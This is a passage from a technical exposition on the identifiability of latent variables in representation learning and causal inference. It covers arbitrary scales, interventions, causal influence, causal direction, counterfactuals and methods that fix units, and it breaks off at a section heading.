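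If an additive scale exists, each cell is the sum of a row value and a column value. Since rb is above qc (0.70 against 0.65), r + b > q + c. Since qa is above pb (0.45 against 0.35), q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c, so ra must be above pc, and it is (0.50 against 0.40).

One additive solution gives the columns the values 0, 3 and 4, and the rows p, q and r the values 0, 5 and 8. The nine sums are in the same order as the nine probabilities, including the tie between ra and qb.

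In Loftus's second example, pc is 0.55 instead of 0.40. Every row and column still rises in the same order, but ra is now below pc, which contradicts the inequality. No increasing map can therefore remove this interaction, even though no curves cross.

A small table can pass the test without determining the scales. Column values of 0, 2 and 3 with row values of 0, 4 and 6 reproduce the first table's order equally well, and the two solutions differ by more than a unit and a zero point. This is why the theorem requires finely spaced levels. Without them, double cancellation may not guarantee that a solution exists. *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that when only one factor is known to have fine enough levels, guaranteeing a solution generally requires cancellation conditions of every order, which combine increasingly long chains of inequalities.

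Noisy data make the conditions hard to test. In the second example, the violation depends on the difference between 0.50 and 0.55. With 100 responses per cell, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the violation could easily be due to chance. A difference of 0.05 would need about 765 responses per cell to reach significance at the 5% level. The two inequalities that set up the test are also uncertain, and if either is wrong, the table no longer tests double cancellation in this way.

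Larger tables involve many overlapping tests. Loftus counts one for every choice of three rows and three columns, which makes 100 for a five-by-five table. Some will probably fail by chance even if the true structure is additive, and a table with a slight interaction may pass them all.

*On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2018) addresses part of this problem with a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions. Another approach is to simulate how many violations would occur by chance if the conditions held, then compare the observed number with the simulated numbers instead of with zero. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* develops this approach for educational and psychological tests, where samples are often small.

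## Intervening on a coordinate and drawing causal conclusions

An analyst can also use a fitted model to produce new data by encoding a picture, changing one coordinate and decoding the result. The purpose is either to see what the coordinate controls or to predict what would happen if someone changed the underlying quantity. Two laboratories may get different pictures depending on how they specify the change.

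### Setting and shifting a coordinate

If laboratories A and B both set the size coordinate to 2, A's decoder draws a disc of size 2 and B's draws one of size e², about 7.39. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe the general case, in which two groups with equivalent models set a latent to the same number c and generate f_a(c) and f_b(c). The two outputs usually differ because c "has no inherent meaning in either model".

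Adding a fixed amount fails too. Starting from a disc of size 1, A adds 1 and gets a disc of size 2. B raises the logarithm from 0 to 1 and gets a disc of size 2.72. Adding δ gives both laboratories the same picture only if

φ⁻¹(φ(z) + δ) = z + δ

As Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out, this holds for every picture and every δ only if φ is a translation, φ(z) = z + c. It fails even for a change of unit, since adding 1 centimetre is not the same as adding 1 millimetre.

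Researchers often illustrate a model with a row of pictures in which one coordinate rises in equal steps. If B raises the logarithm of disc size from 0 to 1 to 2, the discs have sizes 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The order of the pictures is meaningful, but the accelerating growth comes from B's choice of scale. If a theorem restricts the possible changes of scale to affine maps, the analyst can set the step in standard deviations, and the laboratories will agree except possibly on which direction counts as increasing.

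Under the weaker monotone guarantee, the analyst can instead specify an intervention by referring to another picture. To give image 1 the size of image 4, the analyst copies image 4's size coordinate to image 1 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Both laboratories then draw the same picture, even if one has a reversed scale. This requires elementwise identification, because copying a coordinate that mixed size with shade would change both.

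Percentiles work the same way once the orientation is fixed. Suppose the radii are spread evenly from 1 to 10. Moving a disc from the median to the 90th percentile changes A's coordinate from 5.5 to 9.1 and B's from 1.70 to 2.21. Since e^2.21 is about 9.1, both decoders draw the same disc. A laboratory with a reversed scale would draw a disc of radius 1.9.

Editing a picture in this way differs from intervening on size if size influences shade, because the intervention would also change the shade, while the edit keeps the old shade.

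### Beyond the training range

The map φ relates the two laboratories' coordinates only over the range of the training data. Outside that range, decoders that fit the training data equally well can produce entirely different images. A model trained on discs of sizes 1 to 10 therefore gives little guidance about larger ones, and a coordinate expressed as a percentile has no values above 100. Unusual combinations can cause the same problem. If every large disc in the training data is dark, a large pale disc lies outside the support, even though its size and its shade are each common.

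Prediction outside the range therefore needs a further assumption. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, obtain one from recorded actions. Suppose an experimenter turns dials on the drawing program and records their settings A. The dials move the latents Z, which determine the picture X and affect an outcome Y, such as its price:

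Z = MA + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U

M is a matrix, and V and U are noise independent of A. V and U may depend on each other, so a hidden factor can affect both the picture and its price. The aim is to predict the average price at a setting a* that nobody has tried.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that regressing price on the dial settings is not enough, because two models can agree at every setting tried and disagree elsewhere. The pictures supply the missing information. In their model, V can take any value, so even when the dials stay within a narrow range, the noise sometimes carries Z to values that would be typical at a*. The method has four steps:

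1. Train an encoder that preserves the information in the pictures and whose average output is a linear function of A.
2. Regress the encoder's output on A and keep the residuals.
3. Predict Y with the sum of one function of the encoder's output and one function of the residual. The function of the residual absorbs the hidden factor.
4. Use the regression to predict the latents at a*, add each residual in turn, and average the function of the encoder's output from step 3, with a constant that the mean of Y determines.

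Under regularity conditions, the encoders that satisfy step 1 are exactly those that recover Z up to an affine map κ. This is enough because the unknown map cancels:

E[ℓ(Ma* + V)] = E[(ℓ∘κ⁻¹)(κ(Ma* + V))]

The map κ may even mix the latents, so the prediction can be right although no single coordinate has a meaning.

A coordinate known only up to a monotone map would not be enough to predict the effect of a new dial setting by extending a straight line. Suppose, ignoring noise, that dial settings 1, 2 and 3 give discs of sizes 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through laboratory A's values predicts a size of 10 at setting 10. The best-fitting line through laboratory B's natural logarithms of the sizes predicts 4.99, which corresponds to a size of about 147.

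In simulations with 2, 4 and 10 latents, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on settings of A between −1 and 1 and tested on settings between −3 and −1. Their method had much lower errors than a neural network that predicted Y from A, and about the same errors as a version given the true latents. In these simulations, A had a linear effect on the latents everywhere, as the method assumes. In a real application, data from the tried settings cannot show whether the effect stays linear beyond them.

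### What survives in a latent causal model

Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary scale makes it impossible to predict the exact outcome of an intervention, even within the training range. The causal graph can still be read to the extent that the theorem identifies it. Their own theorems recover every arrow but rely on perfect interventions. With imperfect interventions, they note, it may be possible to recover only which variables are upstream of which, without distinguishing direct causes from indirect ones.

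An analyst can also describe an intervention's effect in percentiles. Suppose size is standard normal, and shade equals size plus independent standard normal noise. Setting size to its 90th percentile, 1.28, moves the median shade to 1.28, which is the 82nd percentile of shade without the intervention. These percentiles stay the same under any increasing change of scale for either variable.

For the strength of an arrow, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a definition of causal influence from Dominik Janzing and colleagues. Take an arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ. Cut it, and feed the mechanism that produces Vⱼ with an independent random draw from the distribution of Vᵢ instead of the actual value. The mechanism becomes

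p_cut(vⱼ | other causes) = ∫ p(vⱼ | all causes) p(vᵢ) dvᵢ

while all the other mechanisms stay the same. The causal influence of Vᵢ on Vⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

C(i→j) = E[log p(V) / p_cut(V)]

The average E is over the original distribution. The influence is zero if cutting the arrow changes nothing.

By Theorem 4.2 of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the influence of every arrow stays the same when each latent undergoes its own diffeomorphism and the variables are renamed consistently with the graph. An independent draw of φᵢ(Vᵢ) is φᵢ applied to an independent draw of Vᵢ, so cutting the arrow before changing the scale gives the same result as cutting it afterward. The slopes of the change of scale then cancel in the ratio of densities, as they do for mutual information.

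If the graph contains only the arrow from size to shade, cutting it makes size and shade independent without changing the distribution of either. The influence then equals their mutual information, which for the normal pair above is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, on any scale.

With more variables, influence and mutual information can differ. If a third latent, gloss, equals size plus shade plus standard normal noise, the influence of size on gloss through the direct arrow is again 0.35 nats. The mutual information between size and gloss is higher, at 0.55 nats, because it also includes the route through shade. Their conditional mutual information given shade is only 0.20 nats, because size varies less once shade is known.

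Causal influence has no sign, so it does not show whether size makes discs darker or paler. It also depends on how much the cause varies. If size had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, its influence on shade in the two-variable example would fall to 0.005 nats, although the mechanism would be the same. A difference in influence between two data sets therefore does not by itself show that the mechanism changed.

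### When the treatment or the outcome is latent

Most causal studies estimate an average effect, which is how much changing the treatment changes the average outcome. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues ask when a learned coordinate can replace the true variable in estimating this effect. They call the coordinate causally valid for a quantity g if g(Z) = g(Ẑ), where Z contains the true variables and Ẑ the learned ones. Whether this holds depends on the role of the latent variable.

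Suppose shade equals a times size plus independent noise, so a one-unit increase in size raises the average shade by a. If the learned coordinates are α₁ times size and α₂ times shade, the same calculation gives

(α₂/α₁) a

The two constants are unknown, so the estimate can have any size and, if one constant is negative, the wrong sign. Yao and colleagues conclude that the analyst must either observe both treatment and outcome directly or use an invariant measure such as mutual information.

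When the treatment is measured on a nonlinear scale, it has no single effect to estimate. For example, if the treatment coordinate w is the logarithm of size, the average shade is aeʷ, and its slope with respect to w is ten times as steep at size 10 as at size 1.

However, some average effects stay the same when the latent variable's scale changes, if they do not refer to its units. Suppose the treatment, size, is latent, the outcome is price in dollars, and the five discs sell for $1, $2, $3, $4 and $10 solely because of their size. Changing a disc from the size in image 4 to the size in image 5 raises its price by $6 in every laboratory, but the increase per unit of size is $1 in A and about $6.50 in B.

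If the treatment is observed and the outcome is latent, the problem is the same as comparing two groups, and stochastic dominance again guarantees the sign of the average effect.

### Latent confounders

A latent confounder is easier to handle. Suppose a shop sells the disc pictures as framed prints and wants to know whether a costlier frame raises the sale price. Larger discs get costlier frames and also sell for more, so size confounds the comparison. If size is the only confounder, and frames of each cost occur at every size, the average price at frame cost t is

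E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[E(Y | W, T = t)]

where T is the frame's cost, Y is the sale price, W is size, and do(T = t) means that someone sets the cost to t. In words, one finds the average price of prints with that frame cost at each size, then averages over all sizes.

Replacing W with h(W), where h is invertible, does not change the result, because the groups of prints stay the same, as in the argument for conditional independence. Yao and colleagues use this to show that we can replace a latent confounder with its transform. If there are several confounders, their coordinates can stay mixed, as long as the map is invertible on the whole block.

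The usual shortcut, a linear regression on the treatment and the confounder, does not have this property. Let size Z be standard normal, with frame cost T = Z + e₁ and sale price Y = Z + e₂ in suitable units, where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise. The frame then has no effect on the price. The estimated effect of T depends on the adjustment:

| Adjustment for size | Estimated effect of the frame |
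|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Linear, using exp(Z) | 0.29 |
| Separate averages for each fifth of the prints by size | 0.09 |
| Separate averages for each tenth | 0.04 |
| Linear, using Z | 0 |

Linear adjustment for exp(Z) leaves a bias for the same reason that the partial correlation was 0.29 in the earlier example. Grouping by rank gives the same answer on every monotone scale, and the remaining bias shrinks as the groups get narrower. Given enough data, a flexible regression can again remove the bias.

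### Latent instruments

When a confounder is entirely hidden, an analyst may use an instrument. This is a variable that affects the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose satellite pictures yield a coordinate for I, the wind strength over a fishing ground. Wind changes the catch T of a fleet of sailing boats, and the catch changes the price Y of fish. Wind is an instrument if it affects the price only through the catch and is independent of the price's other causes.

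All three conditions concern dependence and independence, so an invertible change of scale preserves them. For an outcome of the form Y = βT + g(U, ε), where U contains the hidden confounders and ε is noise, Yao and colleagues show that

β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I)

and that h(I) gives the same β. The reason is that h(I) is also independent of U and ε, so Cov(Y, h(I)) = β Cov(T, h(I)).

The calculation fails if the covariance in the denominator is zero after the transformation, which can happen. Suppose the wind strength is 1, 2 or 4, equally often, and the average catches are 0, 3 and 0 tonnes, because the boats stay in harbour in very light or strong wind. The covariance of wind and catch is −1/3. On a logarithmic scale, the three strengths are equally spaced and the covariance is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. Using the average catch at each wind strength as the instrument avoids this,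 because those averages are the same on every scale and their covariance with the catch is 2.

The scale also matters if the effect of an extra tonne varies. Suppose wind strengths 1, 2 and 4 give catches of 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is the square of the catch. The ratio is 2.11 with wind strength as the instrument and 2 with its logarithm, because the two scales weight the steps between catches differently and the steps have different effects.

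### Inferring causal direction from noise

Without interventions, an analyst might try to infer from the noise whether size causes shade or shade causes size. A common approach assumes additive noise, Y = f(X) + N, where N is independent of the cause X. If this model fits in only one direction, the analyst concludes that the causal direction is that one. Jørgensen and Hauberg (2020), in *Reparametrization Invariance for non-parametric Causal Discovery*, object that units should not influence the causal direction, and that after a nonlinear change of scale the noise is generally no longer additive.

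The earlier normal pair of size and shade shows how serious this is. Shade Y equals size X plus independent noise. Because the pair is jointly normal, X also equals Y/2 plus noise independent of Y, so additive noise fits in both directions. Four laboratories with different scales would reach these conclusions:

| Size coordinate | Shade coordinate | Additive noise fits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
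| X | Y | In both directions | None |
| exp(X) | Y | From size to shade only | Size causes shade |
| X | exp(Y) | From shade to size only | Shade causes size |
| exp(X) | exp(Y) | In neither direction | None |

In the second row, Y is still the logarithm of the size coordinate plus independent noise. If we instead model exp(X) as a function of Y, its spread grows with Y, so the noise cannot be independent of Y. In the third row, the two directions are swapped. More data would only make the two laboratories more confident in their opposite conclusions.

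One remedy is to include the unknown scale in the model. Jørgensen and Hauberg cite Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen, who use the model Y = g(f(X) + N), where g is an unknown invertible function, and can still determine the causal direction for many joint distributions. Changing the scale of the cause X alters only f, and changing the scale of the effect Y alters only g, so all laboratories get the same answer. For the normal pair, the model fits in both directions on every scale, so no laboratory draws a conclusion about the direction.

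Jørgensen and Hauberg repeat a simpler comparison on many scales. They measure the share of Y's variance that can be predicted from X, and the share of X's variance that can be predicted from Y, then take the direction with the higher share as the causal one. For the normal pair, both shares are 0.50. Exponentiating size gives 0.50 from size to shade and 0.38 from shade to size, which favours size as the cause. Exponentiating shade instead gives 0.27 from size to shade and 0.50 from shade to size, which favours shade.

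Analysts can apply random invertible functions to both variables, compare the two causal directions after each transformation, and use the share of runs that favour each direction as a measure of confidence. If the runs disagree, the conclusion depends on the scale. But the random functions act on the original values, so laboratories that start from different scales may still get different shares unless they first convert their values to percentiles.

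Data from several environments can provide a criterion that is exactly invariant. Montagna and Locatello assume that the mechanisms stay the same across a base environment and two others, while the distributions of the noise change. If pᵉ is the density in environment e, they calculate for each variable i

Rᵢ = ∂ᵢ(log p⁰ − log p¹) / ∂ᵢ(log p⁰ − log p²)

where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to that variable. For an effect X₂ of X₁, the part of the derivative that comes from the mechanism is the same above and below the line, so it cancels. R₂ then depends only on the noise of X₂ and is independent of X₁. In general, R₁ is not independent of X₂, and this asymmetry reveals the direction.

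A change of scale cancels in the same way, because it leaves the differences in log-density unchanged and multiplies both derivatives by the same factor. Rᵢ therefore stays the same for every observation. The theorem also requires that there are no hidden common causes and that the noise of every variable changes enough between environments.

Montagna and Locatello tested the idea on simulated data with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations in each of three environments. The share of arrows that the inferred causal order ruled out rose from about 0.1 with 3 variables to about 0.3 with 20. Methods that assume additive noise did no better than a random order. The data included linear models with normal noise, for which the causal direction cannot be determined from a single environment. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

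### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question is about a particular observation, such as what shade a given disc would have had if it had been smaller. Answering it requires the disc's own noise value, not just the distribution of the noise. Suppose shade equals size plus noise U, and the disc has size 4 and shade 6. Its noise is 2, so at size 3 its shade would have been 5.

The scale of the noise does not matter. Another model could use U′ = eᵁ and the mechanism "size plus ln U′". The disc's noise is then 7.39, and its shade at size 3 is again 5. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, turn this into a general theorem. They call two causal models with the same variables exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and there is an invertible function hᵢ for each noise variable such that

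- the functions hᵢ together turn the noise distribution of one model into that of the other, and
- f′ᵢ(v, hᵢ(uᵢ)) = fᵢ(v, uᵢ) for all values v of the causes and almost every noise value uᵢ.

Here fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the two models' mechanisms for variable i. Theorem 3.2 states that exogenously isomorphic models give the same answer to every counterfactual question. The proof follows the mechanisms in causal order. At each step, matching noise values produce the same value of the variable, with or without an intervention.

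The function hᵢ must not depend on the values of the causes. For example, another model could set shade to size plus U for discs smaller than 3.5 and to size minus U for larger ones, with U standard normal. Since U and −U have the same distribution, this model agrees with the original on all observations and interventions. But the disc of size 4 and shade 6 now has a noise value of −2, so at size 3 its shade would have been 1 instead of 5. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains the requirement with physical examples. Two models may describe a hidden shove with different numbers, but it must remain the same shove when its context changes.

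Chen and Du show that such reversals cannot occur if the causal order is known, the noise variables are independent, the density is positive everywhere, and each mechanism is strictly monotone in its noise, in the same direction for all values of the causes. Any two models that meet these conditions and fit the observations are exogenously isomorphic. For a single variable, the counterfactual value then has the same conditional percentile as the observed value. The disc's shade is at about the 98th percentile for discs of size 4, so if its size had been 3, its shade would have been at about the 98th percentile for discs of size 3.

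This rule also works when the scales of size and shade themselves are unknown, provided the question refers to observations instead of numbers. Laboratories A and B will give the same answer to "What would this picture have looked like with the size of image 3?" because both find the same conditional percentile and decode it to the same picture.

Interventional data alone cannot verify the monotonicity assumption, because the two models in the example give the same distributions under every intervention. Identifying the latents and their graph from interventions is therefore not enough to justify counterfactuals. Montagna and Locatello's result does extend to counterfactuals, because its assumptions identify the noise variables up to elementwise maps. It assumes, among other things, that the mechanisms are smooth and invertible and that the range of noise values is connected, which together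 rule out a reversal like the one at size 3.5.

### What counts as an intervention

All of these results assume that we know what it means to intervene on a variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that this needs to be made explicit. An intervention is an operation in a mathematical model, whereas an experimenter acts in the world, so someone has to specify which action corresponds to which intervention.

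They illustrate the problem with a dialogue about two quantities, A and B, which have the same joint distribution as size and shade in the normal pair. Sofia believes that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its standard normal distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar then tries other actions until B is 5 and the distribution of A is unchanged, and Sofia declares her prediction confirmed.

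No result could have refuted her prediction, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves the distribution of A unchanged, which is what she predicted. The prediction would have come true even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the observational data also passes every interventional test. They also list four properties that one might want from an interpretation and prove that any interpretation with all four is circular. They then examine five non-circular interpretations, each of which lacks at least one of these properties.

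The problem is worse for latent variables, because nobody can directly observe which latent an action changed. The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that each data set comes from a perfect intervention on one latent. Checking this assumption with only the fitted coordinates may be as circular as Sofia's check. Saengkyongam and colleagues consider direct interventions on latents "inherently ill-defined", so they make predictions only about recorded actions.

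In the disc program, an experimenter can define the intervention before fitting any model, for example, "turn the size dial to setting 5 and leave the shade dial alone". A prediction about the resulting pictures can then fail, and the experimenter can't explain away the failure by deciding afterwards that the action was a different intervention.

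## Adding information that fixes the scale

To support Laboratory A's claim that image 5 has two and a half times the value of image 4, an analyst needs information from outside the pictures. It can come from labels, other instruments, an assumed distribution or a distance between pictures. These sources differ in what the analyst must assume and in whether the resulting numbers describe the discs or only reflect a shared convention.

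### Labelled observations

The most direct way to get magnitudes is to measure a few discs. Suppose an encoder gives two discs the values 2 and 3, and we measure their areas as 10 and 50 square millimetres. If the coordinate increases with area, we can conclude only that a disc with the value 2.5 has an area between 10 and 50. Linear interpolation gives 30, but it would give about 25 if the encoder had learned the exponential of this coordinate, and about 32 if it had learned the logarithm.

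More labels tighten the bounds. If a disc at 2.4 has an area of 18, the area of the disc at 2.5 must lie between 18 and 50. When an analyst labels n randomly chosen pictures, a new picture falls into a gap between labels that contains, on average, a share 2/(n + 2) of the population, counting the open-ended gaps at either end. This is 18% for 9 labels and 2% for 99. A gap with few pictures can still cover a wide range of areas, so choosing the next picture from the middle of the gap with the widest bounds is more efficient than choosing at random.

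Measurement errors can put labels in the wrong order. Isotonic calibration replaces the labels with the nondecreasing sequence closest to them in squared error. Suppose noisy measurements put the radii of images 1 to 5 at 1.1, 2.3, 1.9, 4.2 and 9.8. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.1. If any value were still lower than the one before it, the method would keep averaging neighbours until none was.

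The method uses the coordinate only to sort the pictures, so laboratories A, B and C get the same calibrated radii. *Refactor Analysis* (2026), which uses the method to evaluate factor models, proves that any change of scale that preserves order leaves the calibrated values the same, apart from conventions about ties.

If we assume nothing about the shape of the curve, the typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels where the true curve rises steadily, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. If the relation is straight, fitting a straight line takes only four times as many.

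A stronger guarantee reduces the number of labels needed. If only affine maps remain possible, two exact labels fix the whole scale, and the disc at 2.5 has an area of exactly 30. If only scaling remains possible, one label is enough. An area of 10 at the value 2 then implies an area of 15 at the value 3, so the measured area of 50 would contradict the guarantee. At least one label beyond the number required is therefore useful for checking the guarantee.

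The label must also measure the latent variable itself. If an analyst calibrates size with prices, and price also depends on shade, the calibrated value is the average price of discs of that size. That average will change if the mix of shades changes, even if the sizes don't.

### Units borrowed from an instrument

Sometimes several instruments measure the same hidden quantity, each with its own unit. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) chooses one of them to set the unit. Suppose three devices report

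Y₁ = η + e₁, Y₂ = λ₂η + e₂, Y₃ = λ₃η + e₃

where η is the latent quantity in the first device's units and the errors are independent of η and of each other. The second device's conversion factor is then

λ₂ = Cov(Y₂, Y₃) / Cov(Y₁, Y₃)

because the third device's errors cancel out of both covariances. An experimenter can now state the effect of a treatment on η in the first device's units. Someone who chose the second device would report an effect λ₂ times as large, so the report has to name the device.

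If nothing fixes the scale, it can drift during training. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) combines readings from biased sensors, each with an unknown gain and offset. A large latent quantity with small gains fits the readings as well as a small quantity with large gains. In the paper's experiments, when the latent was not anchored to a sensor, the model's fit to held-out data improved while its error in real units grew. With anchoring, both improved. So a better fit is not evidence that a latent's units are right.

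These methods assume that readings are linear in the latent quantity. For yes-or-no answers, an analyst can instead assume a response curve. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which the probability of a "yes" to question j is

f(βⱼ + αⱼ·z)

with f known, for example the logistic curve. They leave the latent distribution free, apart from setting its mean to zero and its covariance to the identity, which still allows rotations. For almost every choice of parameters, a change in the latent distribution can exactly offset a small change in the parameters, so the data do not determine them exactly. But the ambiguity is at most C·exp(−c(log p)²), where p is the number of questions and C and c are constants. This falls faster than any power of p, so for a long questionnaire the ambiguity is negligible.

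If a model has one latent variable z and a logistic response curve, equal steps in z change the log-odds of a "yes" by equal amounts. This does not make the steps equal amounts of ability or happiness, because we could exponentiate z, rewrite the curve to match and predict the same answers.

Two other sources of scale have come up already: linear mixing, and conjoint measurement from an ordering of combinations.

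### Fixing the latent distribution

An analyst with no labels or instruments can choose the distribution of the latents before training. By Theorem 2.2 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, the remaining maps belong both to 𝒜(F), the maps that the permitted decoders allow, and to 𝒜(P), the maps that the permitted latent distributions allow:

𝒜(F) ∩ 𝒜(P)

Permitting only one latent distribution shrinks 𝒜(P) to the maps that leave that distribution unchanged. For one continuous coordinate on an interval, the only two such maps are the identity and the map that sends the value at each percentile p to the value at percentile 100 − p.

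Choosing a skewed distribution does not remove the reversal. For example, the map φ(z) = −ln(1 − e⁻ᶻ) is decreasing, yet it leaves the exponential distribution with mean 1 unchanged. With several coordinates, many maps that mix them also leave the distribution unchanged, as rotations do for a standard normal distribution.

Data from several environments can exclude all of these maps. Suppose the analyst fixes size to be normal with variance 1 and mean 0 on Monday, and normal with variance 1 and mean 1 on Tuesday. Let φ be a map that leaves both distributions unchanged. The log of Tuesday's density divided by Monday's is z − ½. A change of scale does not alter such a ratio, so its value at φ(z) must equal its value at z:

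φ(z) − ½ = z − ½

Hence φ(z) = z. Neither a reversal nor a jump is possible.

Theorem 4.5 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy generalizes this to exponential families, whose densities have the form

m(z) exp(η·T(z) − a(η))

Here η is a list of K numbers that varies between environments, while the functions m and T stay the same. The identity is the only map left if the analyst fixes η in K + 1 environments, the values of η vary enough, m is positive everywhere, and T is one-to-one. The paper calls such a model strongly identifiable. The theorem requires the values of η to span K dimensions, but the proof works only if the differences between those values span K dimensions. When K = 1, two identical environments could satisfy the stated condition.

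The decoder can be any invertible function, as long as all permitted decoders have the same set of outputs. Even environments that differ only in their means are enough, although they can leave linear mixing unresolved when the model learns the latent distributions.

Fixing one distribution for a coordinate does not worsen the fit, because a flexible decoder can transform a normal distribution into any other continuous one. Fixing two distributions is more restrictive. In the example, it requires Monday's median disc to be at the 16th percentile on Tuesday, or at the 84th if the coordinate is reversed. If the disc is at the 30th percentile instead, no decoder can fit both days.

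To avoid such a misfit, Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest learning the distributions first, freezing them, and publishing their parameters with the results. Laboratories that use the published parameters then get the same scale, which they probably would not if each learned and froze its own.

### Triangular decoders

Restricting the decoder can remove the need for several environments. A triangular monotone map has the form

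x₁ = f₁(z₁), x₂ = f₂(z₁, z₂), x₃ = f₃(z₁, z₂, z₃), …

where each function increases with its last argument. By Theorem 5.1 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, a model with such decoders and one fixed latent distribution, with positive density everywhere, is strongly identifiable.

With a triangular decoder, fixing the distribution of the latents determines their scale. The map between two such decoders is also triangular and increasing. Its first component must leave the distribution of z₁ unchanged, and the only increasing map that does so is the identity. The same argument then applies to z₂ given z₁, and so on. If the model instead learns the distributions of independent latents, each latent keeps its own unknown change of scale.

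The growth chart is a triangular construction with age first. Its results depend on the order of the measurements, and triangular decoders have the same weakness. Suppose standardized age and height are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and a child of average age is one standard deviation taller than average. With standard normal latents, the child's latent values are 0 and 1.67 if age comes first, but 1 and −1.33 if height comes first. Laboratories that use the same order will get the same values, but the data provide no reason to choose one order over the other.

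The theorem also requires as many latents as measurements, which is impractical for pictures. But if two kinds of data share latents, identifying the latents from one kind is enough. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest using a triangular decoder for a few clinical measurements and an ordinary decoder for the same patients' genomic data.

### Reproducible and meaningful magnitudes

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a representation's consistency across training runs from its accuracy. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same values, up to a simple class of maps and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if the values also match a quantity in the process that produced the data, again up to such maps and a small error.

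A convention can make latent values reproducible without preserving the structure of the original scale. If one program draws discs with radii from 1 to 10 and another draws them with radii from 1 to 100, a model with a standard normal latent gives the median disc the value 0 in both cases. Like a percentile, the value locates a disc within its population. The values 0 and 2 are twice as far apart as 0 and 1, but the corresponding radii need not be.

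The common practice of setting each coordinate's variance to one has the same limitation. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for the latent abilities of language models. It also designates benchmarks that each measure only one ability, which identifies what a coordinate represents but not the size of its unit. The unit is one standard deviation among the models in the population, so adding much stronger models would change it. *A Latent Semiparametric Mixture Model for Robust Heterogeneity Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) calls its centring and scaling a convention that does not establish identifiability.

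A fixed distribution does give meaningful magnitudes if it is known to be the true one. Suppose that, according to the drawing program's manual, radii are spread evenly from 1 to 10 centimetres. Once the coordinate has an orientation, the median disc must have a radius of 5.5 centimetres, even though nobody has measured any discs. If the manual is wrong and the logarithms of the radii are spread evenly instead, the true median radius is 3.2 centimetres, and nobody could detect the mistake from the pictures alone.

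*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) reports a recent proof by Klindt and colleagues about models that predict successive states of an environment. If the latents are independent and normal, an encoder trained in a certain way recovers them up to a rotation, which preserves distances. According to the same paper, latent distances are physically meaningful only if the data cover a broad enough range of states.

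Nelson and colleagues get stability from the decoder instead. If the decoder changes distances only slightly, retraining changes the latents only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error. To conclude that the latents also match the real ones, they must assume that the real mixing function changes distances only slightly too, and that the fitted model reconstructs the data perfectly.

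### Distances measured through the decoder

A decoder can also supply a scale even if nothing restricts how it stretches distances. We can measure the distance between two latent points by how much the decoded pictures change between them, rather than by how much the coordinates change.

If z changes by a small amount dz, the picture changes by J dz, where J is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at z. The squared length of the change in the picture is

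dzᵀ JᵀJ dz

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it brings distances between pictures back to the latent space. A path's length is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

Take a decoder with one latent and two measurements, f(z) = (3z, 4z). Each unit of z changes the output by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance from z = 1 to z = 2 is 5. Now let w = z³. The same two observations have the values 1 and 8, and the decoder becomes (3w^(1/3), 4w^(1/3)), whose slope has length (5/3)w^(−2/3). The distance is

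∫₁⁸ (5/3) w^(−2/3) dw = 5(8^(1/3) − 1) = 5

The coordinates differ by 1 in one model and by 7 in the other, but the distance through the decoder is the same.

Syrota and colleagues prove this in general. In their Theorem 4.5, the map between two equally good models preserves the pullback metric, and with it the lengths of paths, angles, volumes and curvature. Theorem 4.7 draws the conclusion for geodesic distances. The reason is that corresponding paths in the two latent spaces decode to the same sequence of pictures. The theorems assume that

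- the latent space is bounded and closed,
- the decoder is smooth and never gives two latent points the same picture,
- every small latent change alters the picture, and
- all permitted decoders have the same set of outputs.

Euclidean distances are identifiable only if the surface of possible pictures is flat. This is because they match distances under the pullback metric, up to a constant factor, only if that metric is the same everywhere (Proposition 4.8). A cylinder is flat in this sense because one can unroll it without stretching, but a sphere is not. If the two distances are exactly equal, the latent variables are determined up to shifts, rotations and reflections.

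For a single latent, the surface is a curve, and every curve is flat in this sense, so the distance along it from a reference picture can serve as the coordinate. With size and shade, the length of a path that changes only size is the same for every elementwise reparameterization, but it may depend on the shade. If the distance between pictures is the total change in darkness, the path for enlarging a pale disc is shorter than the path for enlarging a dark one by the same amount. Size then has no single scale that applies at every shade.

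### Choosing a distance between pictures

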